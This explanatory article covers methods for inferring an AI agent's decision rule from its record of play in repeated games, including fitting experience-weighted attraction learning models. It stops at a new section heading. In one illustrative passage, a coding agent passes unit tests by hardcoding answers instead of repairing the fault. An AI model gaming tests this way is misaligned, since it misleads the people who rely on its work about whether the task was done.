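# Inferring an AI agent's decision rule from its actions in repeated games

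## Repeated games, learning rules and the evidence in a record of actions

Inferring a decision rule from actions means using a player's choices in a game to work out the rule that produced them. Behavioural economists have done this with human subjects since the 1990s. They define a family of possible rules with a few adjustable numbers, then look for the rule that best accounts for the choices people made in the laboratory. The procedure needs only a record of choices and payoffs, so it can also be applied to an AI agent whose inner workings the observer cannot inspect. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied it to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which they accessed only through an interface that takes in text and returns a choice.

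An evaluator with a list of an agent's moves and earnings wants to know which rule produced them and what the agent will do next, perhaps against an opponent it has not yet faced.

### One game and four rules

A stage game is a single round in which each player picks an action, and the players' actions together determine each player's payoff. A repeated game is the same stage game played many times by players who see the results as they go. The action history records each player's action and payoff in each round. A decision rule maps a player's past experience to the probabilities of its next actions.

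This section uses the prisoner's dilemma as its stage game, in which each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D). If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments that made the repeated version famous. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls them the conventional values. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

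Repetition also multiplies the possible rules. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player in a ten-round game could face any of 349,525 histories (counting the empty one at the start), and a complete rule specifies a choice for each. One play of the game shows the agent's choice at ten of them. Nobody can observe enough play to learn a complete rule, so researchers work with small families of rules.

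Four rules come up often. *Always cooperate* ignores the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round. *Win-stay lose-shift* cooperates in the first round, then repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The table shows what each rule plays against an opponent scripted to defect only in the second and fourth rounds.

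| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's script | C | D | C | D | C | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C | 16 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 19 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | C | 15 |

The four rows do not all differ from one another until round five. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the rows are identical because every rule cooperates six times and earns 18 points.

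Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, build a general argument on cases like this. They take the term equifinality from the behavioural sciences, where it means that different processes lead to the same outcome. In one of their examples, two coding agents pass every unit test, one by hardcoding answers to the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault, so their scores don't show which agent made the repair.

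They write π for an agent's policy (their word for a decision rule), M for the score, and φ for the property the evaluator cares about. If two policies have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test is another function, B, computed from the agent's trajectories, that differs between two policies whenever φ does. In the dilemma above, M is the 18 points and φ might be whether the agent retaliates.

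The first item on their research agenda is what they call policy inference from chains of actions, which means recovering the objectives, constraints or heuristics behind a sequence of moves. They ask for automated methods because a person can read a trajectory and describe the agent as cautious, but doing so is slow, subjective and hard to scale. In support, they cite their own earlier work on sequential choices among options with several attributes. That work distinguished agents that search for the best option from agents that settle for a good enough one, and it found brittle heuristics that were not always apparent from the agents' payoffs.

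Cherep and colleagues concede that an ordinary benchmark score is enough when it identifies the property of interest. They argue that adding more scores does not generally solve the problem when it doesn't, because two policies can match on a whole list of outcomes and still differ in strategy. This criticism applies fairly well to research on language models in games. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), part of a line of work on reading policies directly from trained weights, reports that researchers usually score language models in repeated games by their realised payoffs.

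A complete transcript of play would meet the formal definition of a behavioural test wherever the transcripts differ, but an evaluator wants a description of the strategy, and a transcript is far from that. Where the transcripts are identical, as they are against the steady cooperator, no function of them can meet the definition, and the evaluator has to change the opponent. Cherep and colleagues list controlled changes to the environment as the second item on their agenda, but in a repeated game the first item can hardly be carried out without such changes.

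Programmers who enter prisoner's dilemma tournaments face the same problem when their programs must infer an opponent's rule during play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a winning entry by Li, who wanted his program to identify each opponent early and then play the best reply to it. An opening defection sorts opponents quickly, but it also ends any chance of cooperating with grim trigger. Li instead had the program play tit-for-tat for six rounds. This kept cooperation with grim trigger possible but revealed less about opponents, since tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between those that never defect first. The program therefore could not recognise and exploit unconditional cooperators, but it won because few of its opponents were of that type.

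### Rules that learn

None of the four rules changes with practice. A learning model is a family of decision rules in which experience shifts the probability of each action. The literature on games has two main kinds. In reinforcement learning, the player keeps a score for each action, and an action's score changes only in response to the payoff from taking it. This is the behavioural sense of the term, which is also the name of a method for training AI systems. In belief learning, the player uses past play to forecast what others are likely to do and works out from that which action is worth taking (Camerer, Ho and Chong, *Behavioural Game Theory*).

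Suppose the agent cooperates, the opponent defects, and the agent earns 0. A reinforcement learner uses the 0 to update its score for cooperation and leaves its score for defection unchanged. A belief learner adds one defection to its count of the opponent's moves, and so takes into account the forgone payoff of 1 point that defecting would have earned. Experience-weighted attraction, the central model in this literature, includes both kinds of learner as special cases.

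Fictitious play is the simplest belief rule. The player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, uses those frequencies as the forecast for the next round, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent has cooperated in a share p of past rounds, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperation and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, for defection. Defection is always better by 1 + p, so fictitious play defects in every round whatever the history. A noisier version, in which a wider gap in expected payoff makes the better action more likely, defects most against the opponents who have cooperated most. A reinforcement learner facing tit-for-tat may well learn to cooperate, because once both sides cooperate, cooperating keeps earning it 3 points.

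The dilemma is therefore poorly suited to finding out how an agent forecasts. Sohail and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors and the inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. In both games, the best move depends on what the other player is about to do. For the inspection game, they fitted a reinforcement model, fictitious play, and a model in which the player also accounts for how its own moves affect the opponent.

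### Scoring a rule against the record

The likelihood of a rule is the probability it assigns to the actions the agent took. For example, an agent facing the scripted opponent in the table might cooperate in rounds one and two and then play D, D, C. Because real agents make mistakes, we assume that an agent following any candidate rule makes the prescribed move with probability 0.9 and the other move with probability 0.1. The rule's likelihood given the last three choices is the product of the probabilities it assigns to them.

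| Candidate | D in round 3 | D in round 4 | C in round 5 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Grim trigger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Win-stay lose-shift makes the record nine times as probable as grim trigger does. The evaluator includes the coin toss as a check. Without win-stay lose-shift on the list, grim trigger would have ranked first among the named rules, even though it makes the record less probable than a coin toss does.

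Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that maximize the likelihood. If the evaluator fits the slip rate too, it drops to zero for win-stay lose-shift and the likelihood rises to 1. But a rule invented to match the record ("defect in rounds three and four, cooperate in round five") also reaches 1, and it makes no prediction for round six. Evaluators usually guard against this by fitting the model on one part of the record and scoring it on the rest, the held-out data. If the agent defects in round six, a choice to which win-stay lose-shift with a slip rate of zero gave probability zero, the evaluator learns that three choices were too few to set the slip rate. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, tested their model this way, fitting it to part of three experimental data sets and predicting the rest.

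Predicting one move at a time is still a lenient test, because the model is given the agent's real history before each guess. If an agent switches moves once every twenty rounds, the rule "repeat your last move" will predict it correctly nineteen times in twenty but will never produce a switch when it plays by itself. Sohail and colleagues therefore also checked generative accuracy, which is how well the best-fitting model reproduces the observed behaviour when it plays the game by itself. It did so better for some groups of language models than for others, and they accept that this limits what the fits can show about the underlying process.

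### What a language model learns during a game

When a language model plays a repeated game, its weights usually stay fixed while its prompt changes from round to round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a typical prompt, which contained the rules with their payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 in the standard prisoner's dilemma), a list of both players' actions in every earlier round, and a request for the next choice. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". The model can adjust to its opponent only by reading the list of earlier actions, a process AI researchers call in-context learning.

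The past experience in the definition of a decision rule is then whatever the experimenter puts in the prompt, which varies between studies. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the model received all previous rounds as a series of chat messages. Sohail and colleagues kept only the last ten rounds, to roughly match human working memory. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), copies of a small open model set prices after reading their own last 30 rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used hundred-round experiments to compare a fixed partner, whose past moves were listed in the prompt, with partners who changed from round to round. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues presented the history sometimes as a table and sometimes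 as a narrative. An inferred rule thus describes the model together with its prompt. For example, an agent that sees only the last ten rounds can respond to earlier rounds only through their effects on the moves it sees.

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, which Sohail and colleagues set for every model except GPT-5, a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt. The probabilities in a fitted learning model then mostly reflect the evaluator's ignorance of the rule, not randomness in the agent's choices. In the pricing experiments, agents that always gave their most probable answer all played identically, and the experimenters had to raise the temperature to get different play.

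Some agents carry experience from one game to the next. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) compares human players with "self-evolving" language agents, whose behaviour changes as they accumulate games. Such an agent's decision rule depends on its earlier games as well as the current one.

### Predicting the action, naming the rule, naming the goal

An evaluator may want to predict an agent's next action, identify its decision rule, or identify the goal that the rule serves. An evaluator can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, and Affonso's data on 25 language models show where this happens.

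An observer can predict much of a model's play from how often it cooperates after each of its opponent's moves, without taking a view on its strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection, so anyone who knows the opponent's last move can forecast the model's next one, at least against similar opponents.

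Affonso describes Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and Gemini 3 Flash as consistent with grim trigger. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 83.6 per cent of rounds after the opponent cooperated and 0.3 per cent after it defected. The 0.3 per cent figure cannot support the distinction, because a pure tit-for-tat player would also never cooperate right after a defection. The two rules differ when the opponent goes back to cooperating, since tit-for-tat then cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. The 83.6 per cent figure pools those rounds with rounds before any defection, when both rules cooperate.

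An observer does not always need to identify the exact rule to respond well to it. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study an observer who watches many pairs of players, all following one hidden rule with a memory of one round and making rare mistakes. If half the pairs are cooperating and half defecting at any moment, two rules fit the record. They differ only in what a player does after one side has cooperated and the other defected, which the observer hardly ever sees. Always defecting is the best reply to both, so the observer does not need to know which one the players follow. If nearly everyone defects, three rules fit and their best replies differ, so an observer who cannot tell them apart may choose a worse reply.

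Goals are even harder to infer. Affonso told the models that the game would last ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, which Affonso interprets as building a reputation in order to exploit it. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that this model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. An agent that cared about the other player's points could cooperate at that rate, but so could one that cared only about its own points and overlooked that a last-round defection can't be punished.

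## Experience-weighted attraction: the model and how it is fitted

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's experience-weighted attraction (EWA) model uses one set of equations to cover both reinforcement learning and belief learning, which economists in the 1990s often treated as fundamentally different accounts of how people improve at a game. One parameter sets how much a player responds to payoffs it did not receive. An evaluator can estimate that parameter from the record of play instead of deciding beforehand which kind of learner the player is.

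### The equations

An EWA player carries two kinds of number from one round to the next. Every action has an attraction, and the player also has an experience weight, N, which sets how heavily the past counts against the newest round. When round t ends, the experience weight becomes

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the stock of earlier experience. The attraction of action j becomes

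A_j(t) = (φN(t − 1)A_j(t − 1) + w_j(t)u_j(t)) / N(t).

Here u_j(t) is the payoff that action j earned in round t, or would have earned against what the opponent did. The weight w_j(t) is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action, so δ is the weight on forgone payoffs. The decay φ shrinks the old attraction. A logit rule then turns attractions into probabilities for the next round:

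P_j(t + 1) = exp(λA_j(t)) / Σ_k exp(λA_k(t)),

where the sum runs over all the actions. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows it becomes nearly certain to take the action with the highest attraction.

In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong interpret the parameters psychologically. A high δ may reflect imagination or regret, or good information about the payoffs the other actions would have given. A low φ may mean that the player forgets, or that it deliberately discards old evidence because it thinks its surroundings are changing. Fitting the model can't distinguish between these interpretations. A language model with the whole history in its prompt hasn't lost any of it, so a low φ would mean only that old rounds have little effect on its choices.

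The parameter ρ determines how payoffs accumulate in an attraction. If ρ = φ, the attraction is a weighted average of payoffs, and if ρ = 0, it is a running total. Suppose a player with φ = 0.9 earns 3 points for cooperating in every round. The average approaches 3 and the total approaches 30. With λ = 1 and an attraction of 0 for defection, a player who averages would still defect about one time in twenty, while a player who totals would practically never defect. The chapter replaces ρ with a parameter κ, defined by ρ = φ(1 − κ), which runs from 0 for averages to 1 for totals. κ therefore measures how firmly a player sticks with what has worked.

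### Reinforcement and belief learning as special cases

Setting δ = 0 and ρ = 0 removes forgone payoffs and fixes the experience weight at 1. This gives cumulative reinforcement, in which each action's attraction is φ times its old value plus whatever the player has just earned by taking it. Setting δ = 1 and ρ = φ makes each attraction a weighted average of what the action would have earned in every past round, with recent rounds counting more. Camerer and Ho (1999) give the same two settings and state that the second yields exactly the expected payoffs of weighted fictitious play, in which the forecast gives recent moves more weight than old ones.

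The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the equivalence. Suppose a player initially thinks its opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and gives this forecast the weight of one round. Its expected payoffs are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The opponent then cooperates. With φ = 0.9, weighted fictitious play raises the forecast of cooperation to (0.9 × 0.5 + 1)/1.9, or 0.763, and the expected payoffs to 2.29 and 4.05. EWA with δ = 1 updates the two attractions directly, to (0.9 × 1.5 + 3)/1.9 and (0.9 × 3 + 5)/1.9, which are also 2.29 and 4.05. The EWA player never makes a forecast but chooses exactly as a forecaster would, so an observer cannot tell from its actions whether it has an opponent model.

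Other parameter settings give other familiar rules. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 1, the model is ordinary fictitious play, which weights every past round equally. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 0, the player responds only to its opponent's last action. With δ = 0 and ρ = φ, the player averages the payoffs it has received from each action and ignores what it would have earned from the actions it didn't take.

The best-known reinforcement model, by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, is close to the cumulative case but uses a different choice rule. In its simplest form, every action starts with a positive score, each payoff is added to the score of the action that earned it, and the chance of choosing an action is its share of the total score. If cooperation and defection both start at 1, a round of mutual cooperation raises the cooperation score to 4 and the chance of cooperating to 4/5. If they both start at 10,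 the same round raises the chance only to 13/23, or 0.57. Higher starting scores therefore make learning slower, and learning also slows as points accumulate. A fuller version adds forgetting and a form of experimentation that credits a small part of each payoff to the actions not taken.

Camerer and Ho compared the logit rule with a power rule, in which an action's probability is its score raised to some power, divided by the sum of all the actions' scores raised to that power. In *Experience weighted attraction learning in coordination games*, they report that the logit rule never fitted worse and generally fitted better.

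### One round of mutual cooperation

Suppose a player starts the prisoner's dilemma with both attractions at 0, N(0) = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Because the attractions are equal, it is equally likely to cooperate or defect in round one. Suppose both players cooperate. The experience weight rises to 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. Cooperation earned 3 points, so its attraction is 3/1.9, or 1.58. Defection would have earned 5, so its attraction is 5δ/1.9. The table compares three players who differ only in δ. The last column applies if both players cooperate again in round two.

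| δ | Attraction of C | Attraction of D | Chance of C in round 2 | Likelihood of C, C | Chance of C in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.63 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The first choice gives an evaluator no evidence about δ, because its probability is one half under all three values. A second cooperation is about 3.2 times as probable under δ = 0 as under δ = 1 (0.83 versus 0.26). If the opponent cooperated again in round two and the player cooperates a third time, the ratio rises to about 14.

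Mutual cooperation favours cooperation only when 5δ is less than 3, or δ is below 0.6. A long run of it will therefore push the estimate of δ down, whatever the player's reasons for cooperating. A player that knew it could have had 5 points but held back because it expected retaliation would leave the same record as a player that never considered defecting. Such a run also can't be used to estimate δ and λ separately, because while both sides cooperate, the player's choice probabilities depend on them only through λ(3 − 5δ). For example, δ = 0.5 with λ = 6 gives the same probabilities as δ = 0 with λ = 1.

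The starting values also affect the player's choices. The row for δ = 1 does not exactly match fictitious play, because defection earns at least 1 point against any opponent, so no forecast could give it an expected payoff of 0. If the player had started from the even forecast used in the earlier check, its chance of cooperating in round two would have been 0.15 instead of 0.26.

These equations assign attractions to the actions C and D, which limits the strategies they can describe. Suppose defection has the higher attraction and the player defects. If the opponent cooperated, the update adds 5 points for defection and at most 3 for cooperation. If the opponent defected, it adds 1 point for defection and nothing for cooperation. Defection keeps the higher attraction in both cases, so a player with a very high λ never returns to cooperation once it defects. Such a player plays grim trigger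 if it starts by cooperating and has φ = 0 and a δ between 0 and 0.6. No setting makes it play tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, because both rules can return to cooperation after a defection. A player with a lower λ sometimes returns to cooperation, but by chance.

Camerer, Ho and Chong acknowledge in *Behavioural Game Theory* that players may often be choosing among history-dependent strategies, but they leave the matter to future work. One way to allow for such strategies is to give each recent history its own set of attractions.

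### Estimating the parameters

To fit EWA, an evaluator first lists, for each round, the action the player took, what it earned, and what each other action would have earned against the opponent's move (the forgone payoffs). If the payoff table is public, the evaluator can read the forgone payoffs from it. If players could not know them, modellers substitute a guess, such as the average of the possible values. Camerer, Ho and Chong also subtract the game's lowest payoff from every payoff so that none is negative. The prisoner's dilemma above needs no such adjustment because its lowest payoff is already 0.

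The attractions need starting values. The evaluator can estimate them as extra parameters, choose them to match how often players took each action in the first round, or derive them from a theory of how people play a game they have never seen. *Behavioural Game Theory* describes one such theory, the cognitive hierarchy. Players who take no steps of reasoning choose at random, those who take one step respond to the random players, those who take two respond to a mixture of those two groups, and so on. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone who takes at least one step defects. If the average is 1.5 steps, about 22 per cent of players take none, and half of those cooperate by chance, so the theory predicts 11 per cent cooperation in round one. For a single AI agent, matching the first-round frequencies is usually practical, because the evaluator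 can restart the game many times and count the first moves.

The evaluator picks trial values for δ, φ, ρ and λ and applies the equations to each round in the record. The likelihood is again the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the player's actual choices. Since a product of several hundred probabilities is extremely small, programs add up their logarithms instead. For the two cooperative choices above, the log-likelihood is −0.88 at δ = 0, −1.26 at δ = 0.5 and −2.05 at δ = 1, where values nearer zero mean a better fit. A search routine adjusts the trial values until the log-likelihood stops rising, and the final values are the maximum-likelihood estimates.

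Ichimura and Bracht (2001) studied this method alongside another, which fits the model to the entire path of play by minimising the mean squared deviation. Camerer, Ho and Chong had simulated whole paths in several earlier publications, and report in *Behavioural Game Theory* that the two approaches led them to the same conclusions. They also warn that a model can match the overall frequency of each action without reproducing how a player's choices depend on what has just happened. An evaluator would need to examine that dependence to tell tit-for-tat from a player that cooperates at random half the time.

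The choice of game affects how much a record of play can contribute to the estimates. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) analyses the long-run behaviour of a slightly simplified EWA in every game with two players and two actions. In coordination games, players who adjust quickly soon settle on one outcome. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, players who adjust quickly commonly cycle and sometimes behave chaotically. Players who have settled repeat the same actions, and each repetition adds less to the estimates than a change of action would.

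The evaluator also has to decide whether to pool players. A pooled fit estimates one set of parameters for all players, which requires few choices from each but can mislead when players differ. Suppose half the players always take one action, the other half always take the other, and nobody learns. Each player's past choices then predict its future choices very well. A pooled EWA model can account for this only by assuming that taking an action strongly reinforces it, which means a low δ. Nathaniel Wilcox found in 2003 that differences between players lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, where players randomise. *Behavioural Game Theory* accepts that this may explain why low values often fit such games. An evaluator who pools several AI models, or one model under several prompts, risks the same error.

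Separate fits avoid that problem, but each uses far fewer choices, and in simulations fitting methods do not always recover the parameters that generated the data. Collecting more data is easier with an AI agent than with a person, who remembers earlier rounds. An evaluator can restart the same model without that memory as often as the budget allows, though at temperature 0 the repeated runs may add little.

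EWA will fit any record at least as well as its special cases do, so a fair comparison needs held-out data or a penalty for each parameter. Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated their models on 70 per cent of the subjects in each experiment, then used those estimates to predict every choice made by the other 30 per cent. This tests whether the estimates generalize to new people, but an evaluator interested in one agent would hold out later rounds, or whole games against other opponents.

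The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are the usual ways to penalize a model for extra parameters. EWA has five parameters in the chapter's comparisons and weighted fictitious play has two. Under the Akaike criterion, EWA counts as the better model only if its three extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by more than 3. The Bayesian criterion's threshold grows with the amount of data, and with 100 choices it is stricter, at about 6.9.

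### What people's choices showed

In 1999, Camerer and Ho applied the model to data from three kinds of experiment. In the constant-sum games, one player's gain was the other's loss, and subjects chose among four or six actions in each of 40 rounds. In the median-action game, members of a group earned more by choosing close to the group's median. In the beauty contest, everyone picked a number up to 100, and the person closest to a stated fraction of the average won.

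Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so subjects gave a forgone payoff about half the weight of a received one. Estimates of φ lay between about 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. EWA generally outperformed both special cases, although belief models did better in some of the constant-sum games. The working-paper version by Camerer and Ho adds that reinforcement models often beat belief models on the data used for fitting but then did worse on the data held back, so choosing a model by fit alone would have meant picking the one that predicted less well.

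Roth and Erev's evidence came from longer games. In 1998 Erev and Roth reported that simple learning models predicted play in games with mixed equilibria better than the equilibrium did. However, experimenters can hardly avoid choosing games that interest them, and results from hand-picked games do not show how accurate a model will be on average. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem by drawing two-action constant-sum games at random. Each pair of subjects played just one of these games, for 500 rounds.

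An average δ of 0.5 could mean that everybody gives forgone payoffs half weight, or that the subjects are a mixture of pure reinforcement learners and pure belief learners. In *Experience weighted attraction learning in coordination games*, Camerer and Ho allowed for two groups with different parameters and found that players differed. They also let the parameters change during the game and found only very slight changes, which somewhat supports the usual practice of holding them fixed.

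In 2008, Teck-Hua Ho, Xin Wang and Camerer estimated a separate set of parameters for each player. Their subjects knew only the possible payoffs of the actions they had not chosen, so the researchers had to fill in the forgone payoffs. They tried the last payoff the player had received from the action, the average of the possible payoffs, and the true payoff, as though the player had guessed it. All three improved EWA's predictions. The players fell into two clusters, but neither matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning. So, at least in that experiment, the intermediate estimates did not result from averaging over reinforcement learners and belief learners.

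Another line of work measured beliefs directly. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* uses a two-action constant-sum game that subjects played for 60 rounds, some against one fixed opponent and some against opponents drawn at random. Before every choice, subjects were asked to forecast the opponent's move and were paid for accuracy. The experimenters could then fit a belief model to each person's choices, using the stated forecasts, and compare it with EWA and with Erev and Roth's model. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter reported in 2002, from experiments of this design, that the model with stated forecasts did better than both of the others. The forecasts also differed sharply from those that fictitious play would derive from the opponent's past moves.

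This weakens any conclusion against belief learning that rests on actions alone. When weighted fictitious play fits badly, the player may still be forecasting and responding to its forecasts, and the modeller may have reconstructed those forecasts wrongly. An evaluator could ask a language model for its forecasts too, but the evidence would then include more than actions, and asking might change how the model plays.

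### Parameters that adjust themselves

Critics complained that EWA has too many parameters. The estimates also change from game to game. *Behavioural Game Theory* plots estimates from 20 data sets, which are scattered over much of the possible range, though many from games with mixed equilibria lie close to averaged reinforcement. Somebody who has fitted EWA to one game therefore doesn't know which values to use for the next.

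Self-tuning EWA calculates most of the parameters from the player's experience and leaves only λ to estimate. The central formula sets φ according to how surprising the opponent's last move was. Let h_k be the share of all rounds so far, including the latest, in which the opponent chose action k, and let r_k be 1 for the action it has just chosen and 0 for the rest. The surprise index S is the sum of (h_k − r_k)² over all actions, and φ = 1 − S/2.

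If an opponent cooperates nine times and then defects, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so S is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and φ falls to 0.19, which means the player discards most of what it had learned. If the opponent had cooperated and defected equally often, S would be 0.5 and φ would be 0.75, because one more defection from an erratic opponent is weak evidence of change. The model smooths φ so that it starts at 0.5 and moves gradually towards the value from the formula. In games with mixed equilibria, where players normally change actions, the model compares the opponent's history with its last few moves instead of only the latest one.

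The other formulas are rougher. The weight δ equals φ divided by the number of actions that players mix over in equilibrium. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma that number is 1, so δ equals φ. The lock-in parameter κ depends on how unevenly the player's choices are spread over the available actions. In a game without mixing, φ and δ both approach 1 as the opponent's play settles down, and if κ is 0, the player's learning rule becomes fictitious play.

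Camerer, Ho and Chong compared the models on seven games. In the continental divide game, seven players earned payoffs that depended on the number they chose and the group's median, and small differences at the start led groups to very different outcomes. The pricing game is a version of the traveller's dilemma, the patent game is a research race, and the pot games involve entry into two markets of different sizes. The table gives log-likelihoods for the held-out subjects.

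| Game | Choices predicted | EWA | Self-tuning EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 315 | −460 | −470 | −565 | −557 |
| Median action | 160 | −83 | −104 | −95 | −105 |
| Beauty contest | 580 | −2042 | −2119 | −2051 | −2504 |
| Pricing | 160 | −443 | −445 | −465 | −561 |
| Constant-sum | 960 | −1387 | −1382 | −1405 | −1392 |
| Patent race | 1,760 | −1878 | −1897 | −2279 | −1864 |
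| Pot games | 739 | −437 | −436 | −471 | −429 |
| One fit for all seven | 4,674 | −7100 | −6852 | −7935 | −9128 |

With parameters estimated separately for each game, EWA came first in four games, reinforcement in two and self-tuning EWA in one. Weighted fictitious play was never first, even in the constant-sum games, where belief models had sometimes done well in 1999. But the gaps in constant-sum games are small, with only 23 units between the best and worst models over 960 choices. In the equilibrium of such a game, every action a player mixes between has the same average payoff, so the learning rules' predictions differ little.

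The last row comes from fits in which all parameters except λ were the same across the seven games. Self-tuning EWA did best, giving the subjects' choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.23, compared with 0.22 for EWA, 0.18 for weighted fictitious play and 0.14 for reinforcement. Its improvement over EWA was small, but it has far fewer parameters to estimate. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) likewise reports that self-tuning EWA predicts behaviour in new games as well as EWA does, and reliably better than an equilibrium model with noisy choices.

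Some readers suspected overfitting because the modellers had chosen the formulas after looking at these games. In 2001, Camerer, Ho and Chong invited other researchers to send data and promised to analyse whatever arrived. They received three samples, and *Behavioural Game Theory* reports on one, a beauty contest with 80 choices to predict. EWA and weighted fictitious play tied at −279, self-tuning EWA scored −309 and reinforcement −344. The new formulas predicted reasonably well, though the game was very similar to one the modellers had already looked at.

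In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong also judged each model's usefulness by calculating how much more subjects would have earned by following its recommendations, allowing for the effect of a changed move on later rounds. Most of the models would have raised earnings, and self-tuning EWA would have raised them most. For an evaluator who has to deal with an agent, this may be a better test than log-likelihood, because a model can be wrong in many details and still lead to a good reply.

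None of the seven games was a prisoner's dilemma, and the self-tuning formulas are less suited to that game. An opponent who always cooperates never does anything surprising, so the smoothed φ reaches 0.75 in the second round. δ rises with it, passing the 0.6 at which mutual cooperation begins to favour defection. Self-tuning EWA therefore predicts that players will learn to defect against a steady cooperator. This seems to fit Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, since it nearly always answered cooperation with cooperation in Affonso's games. Ordinary EWA could fit such behaviour with a low δ, but it would then describe a cooperative player as one that gives little weight to the payoffs it forgoes.

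### Players who anticipate and teach

The players described so far react only to past rounds, but a player might also realise that its opponent is learning. In the beauty contest, for example, winning numbers fall from round to round as people adjust to earlier results, and a player who anticipates this can pick a lower number than experience alone would suggest. *Behavioural Game Theory* reports that learning models without such players underestimate how fast the numbers fall, and that adding them improves the fit substantially.

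Sophisticated EWA, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2002, assumes a mixture of adaptive and sophisticated players. Adaptive players follow the EWA equations. Sophisticated players use those equations to forecast what adaptive players will do, and choose the best reply. One new parameter gives the actual share of sophisticated players, and another gives the sophisticated players' estimate of that share, which may be wrong. If the actual share is zero, the model reduces to ordinary EWA.

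A sophisticated player may look only one round ahead, or it may consider how its current choice will change what the learner does later. Camerer, Ho and Chong call the latter strategic teaching. Suppose the learner from the worked round, with δ = 0, cooperates in round one. If its partner also cooperates, the learner will cooperate in the next round with probability 0.83. If the partner defects, the learner's cooperation earns nothing, both attractions stay at 0, and the probability is 0.5. Defecting gains the partner 2 points immediately but lowers the probability that the learner cooperates in the next round by 0.33. That cooperation would be worth 4 points to a partner who defects in that round, so the expected loss is about 1.3 points. In a two-round game, the partner therefore does better to defect at once. Teaching the learner to cooperate can benefit the partner only if the effect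 lasts for more than one later round.

The 2002 paper fitted the model to beauty contests and to repeated trust games, in which a borrower can build a reputation by repaying loans and then exploit it by defaulting near the end. The extended model described and predicted play better than ordinary EWA. It also predicted play better than a noisy version of the standard economic theory of reputation, in which lenders try to infer whether the borrower is inherently honest.

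The distinction matters for AI agents because ordinary EWA has no term for the number of rounds left. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round. An ordinary EWA player that had been rewarded for cooperating would have no reason to stop then, but a teacher would, because it had nobody left to teach. An evaluator can also test for this difference by varying whether the agent will meet the same partner again. Given identical histories, an ordinary EWA player chooses the same way in both cases, but a far-sighted teacher has a reason to give up points now only if it will meet that partner later.

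## What a record of actions can identify in principle

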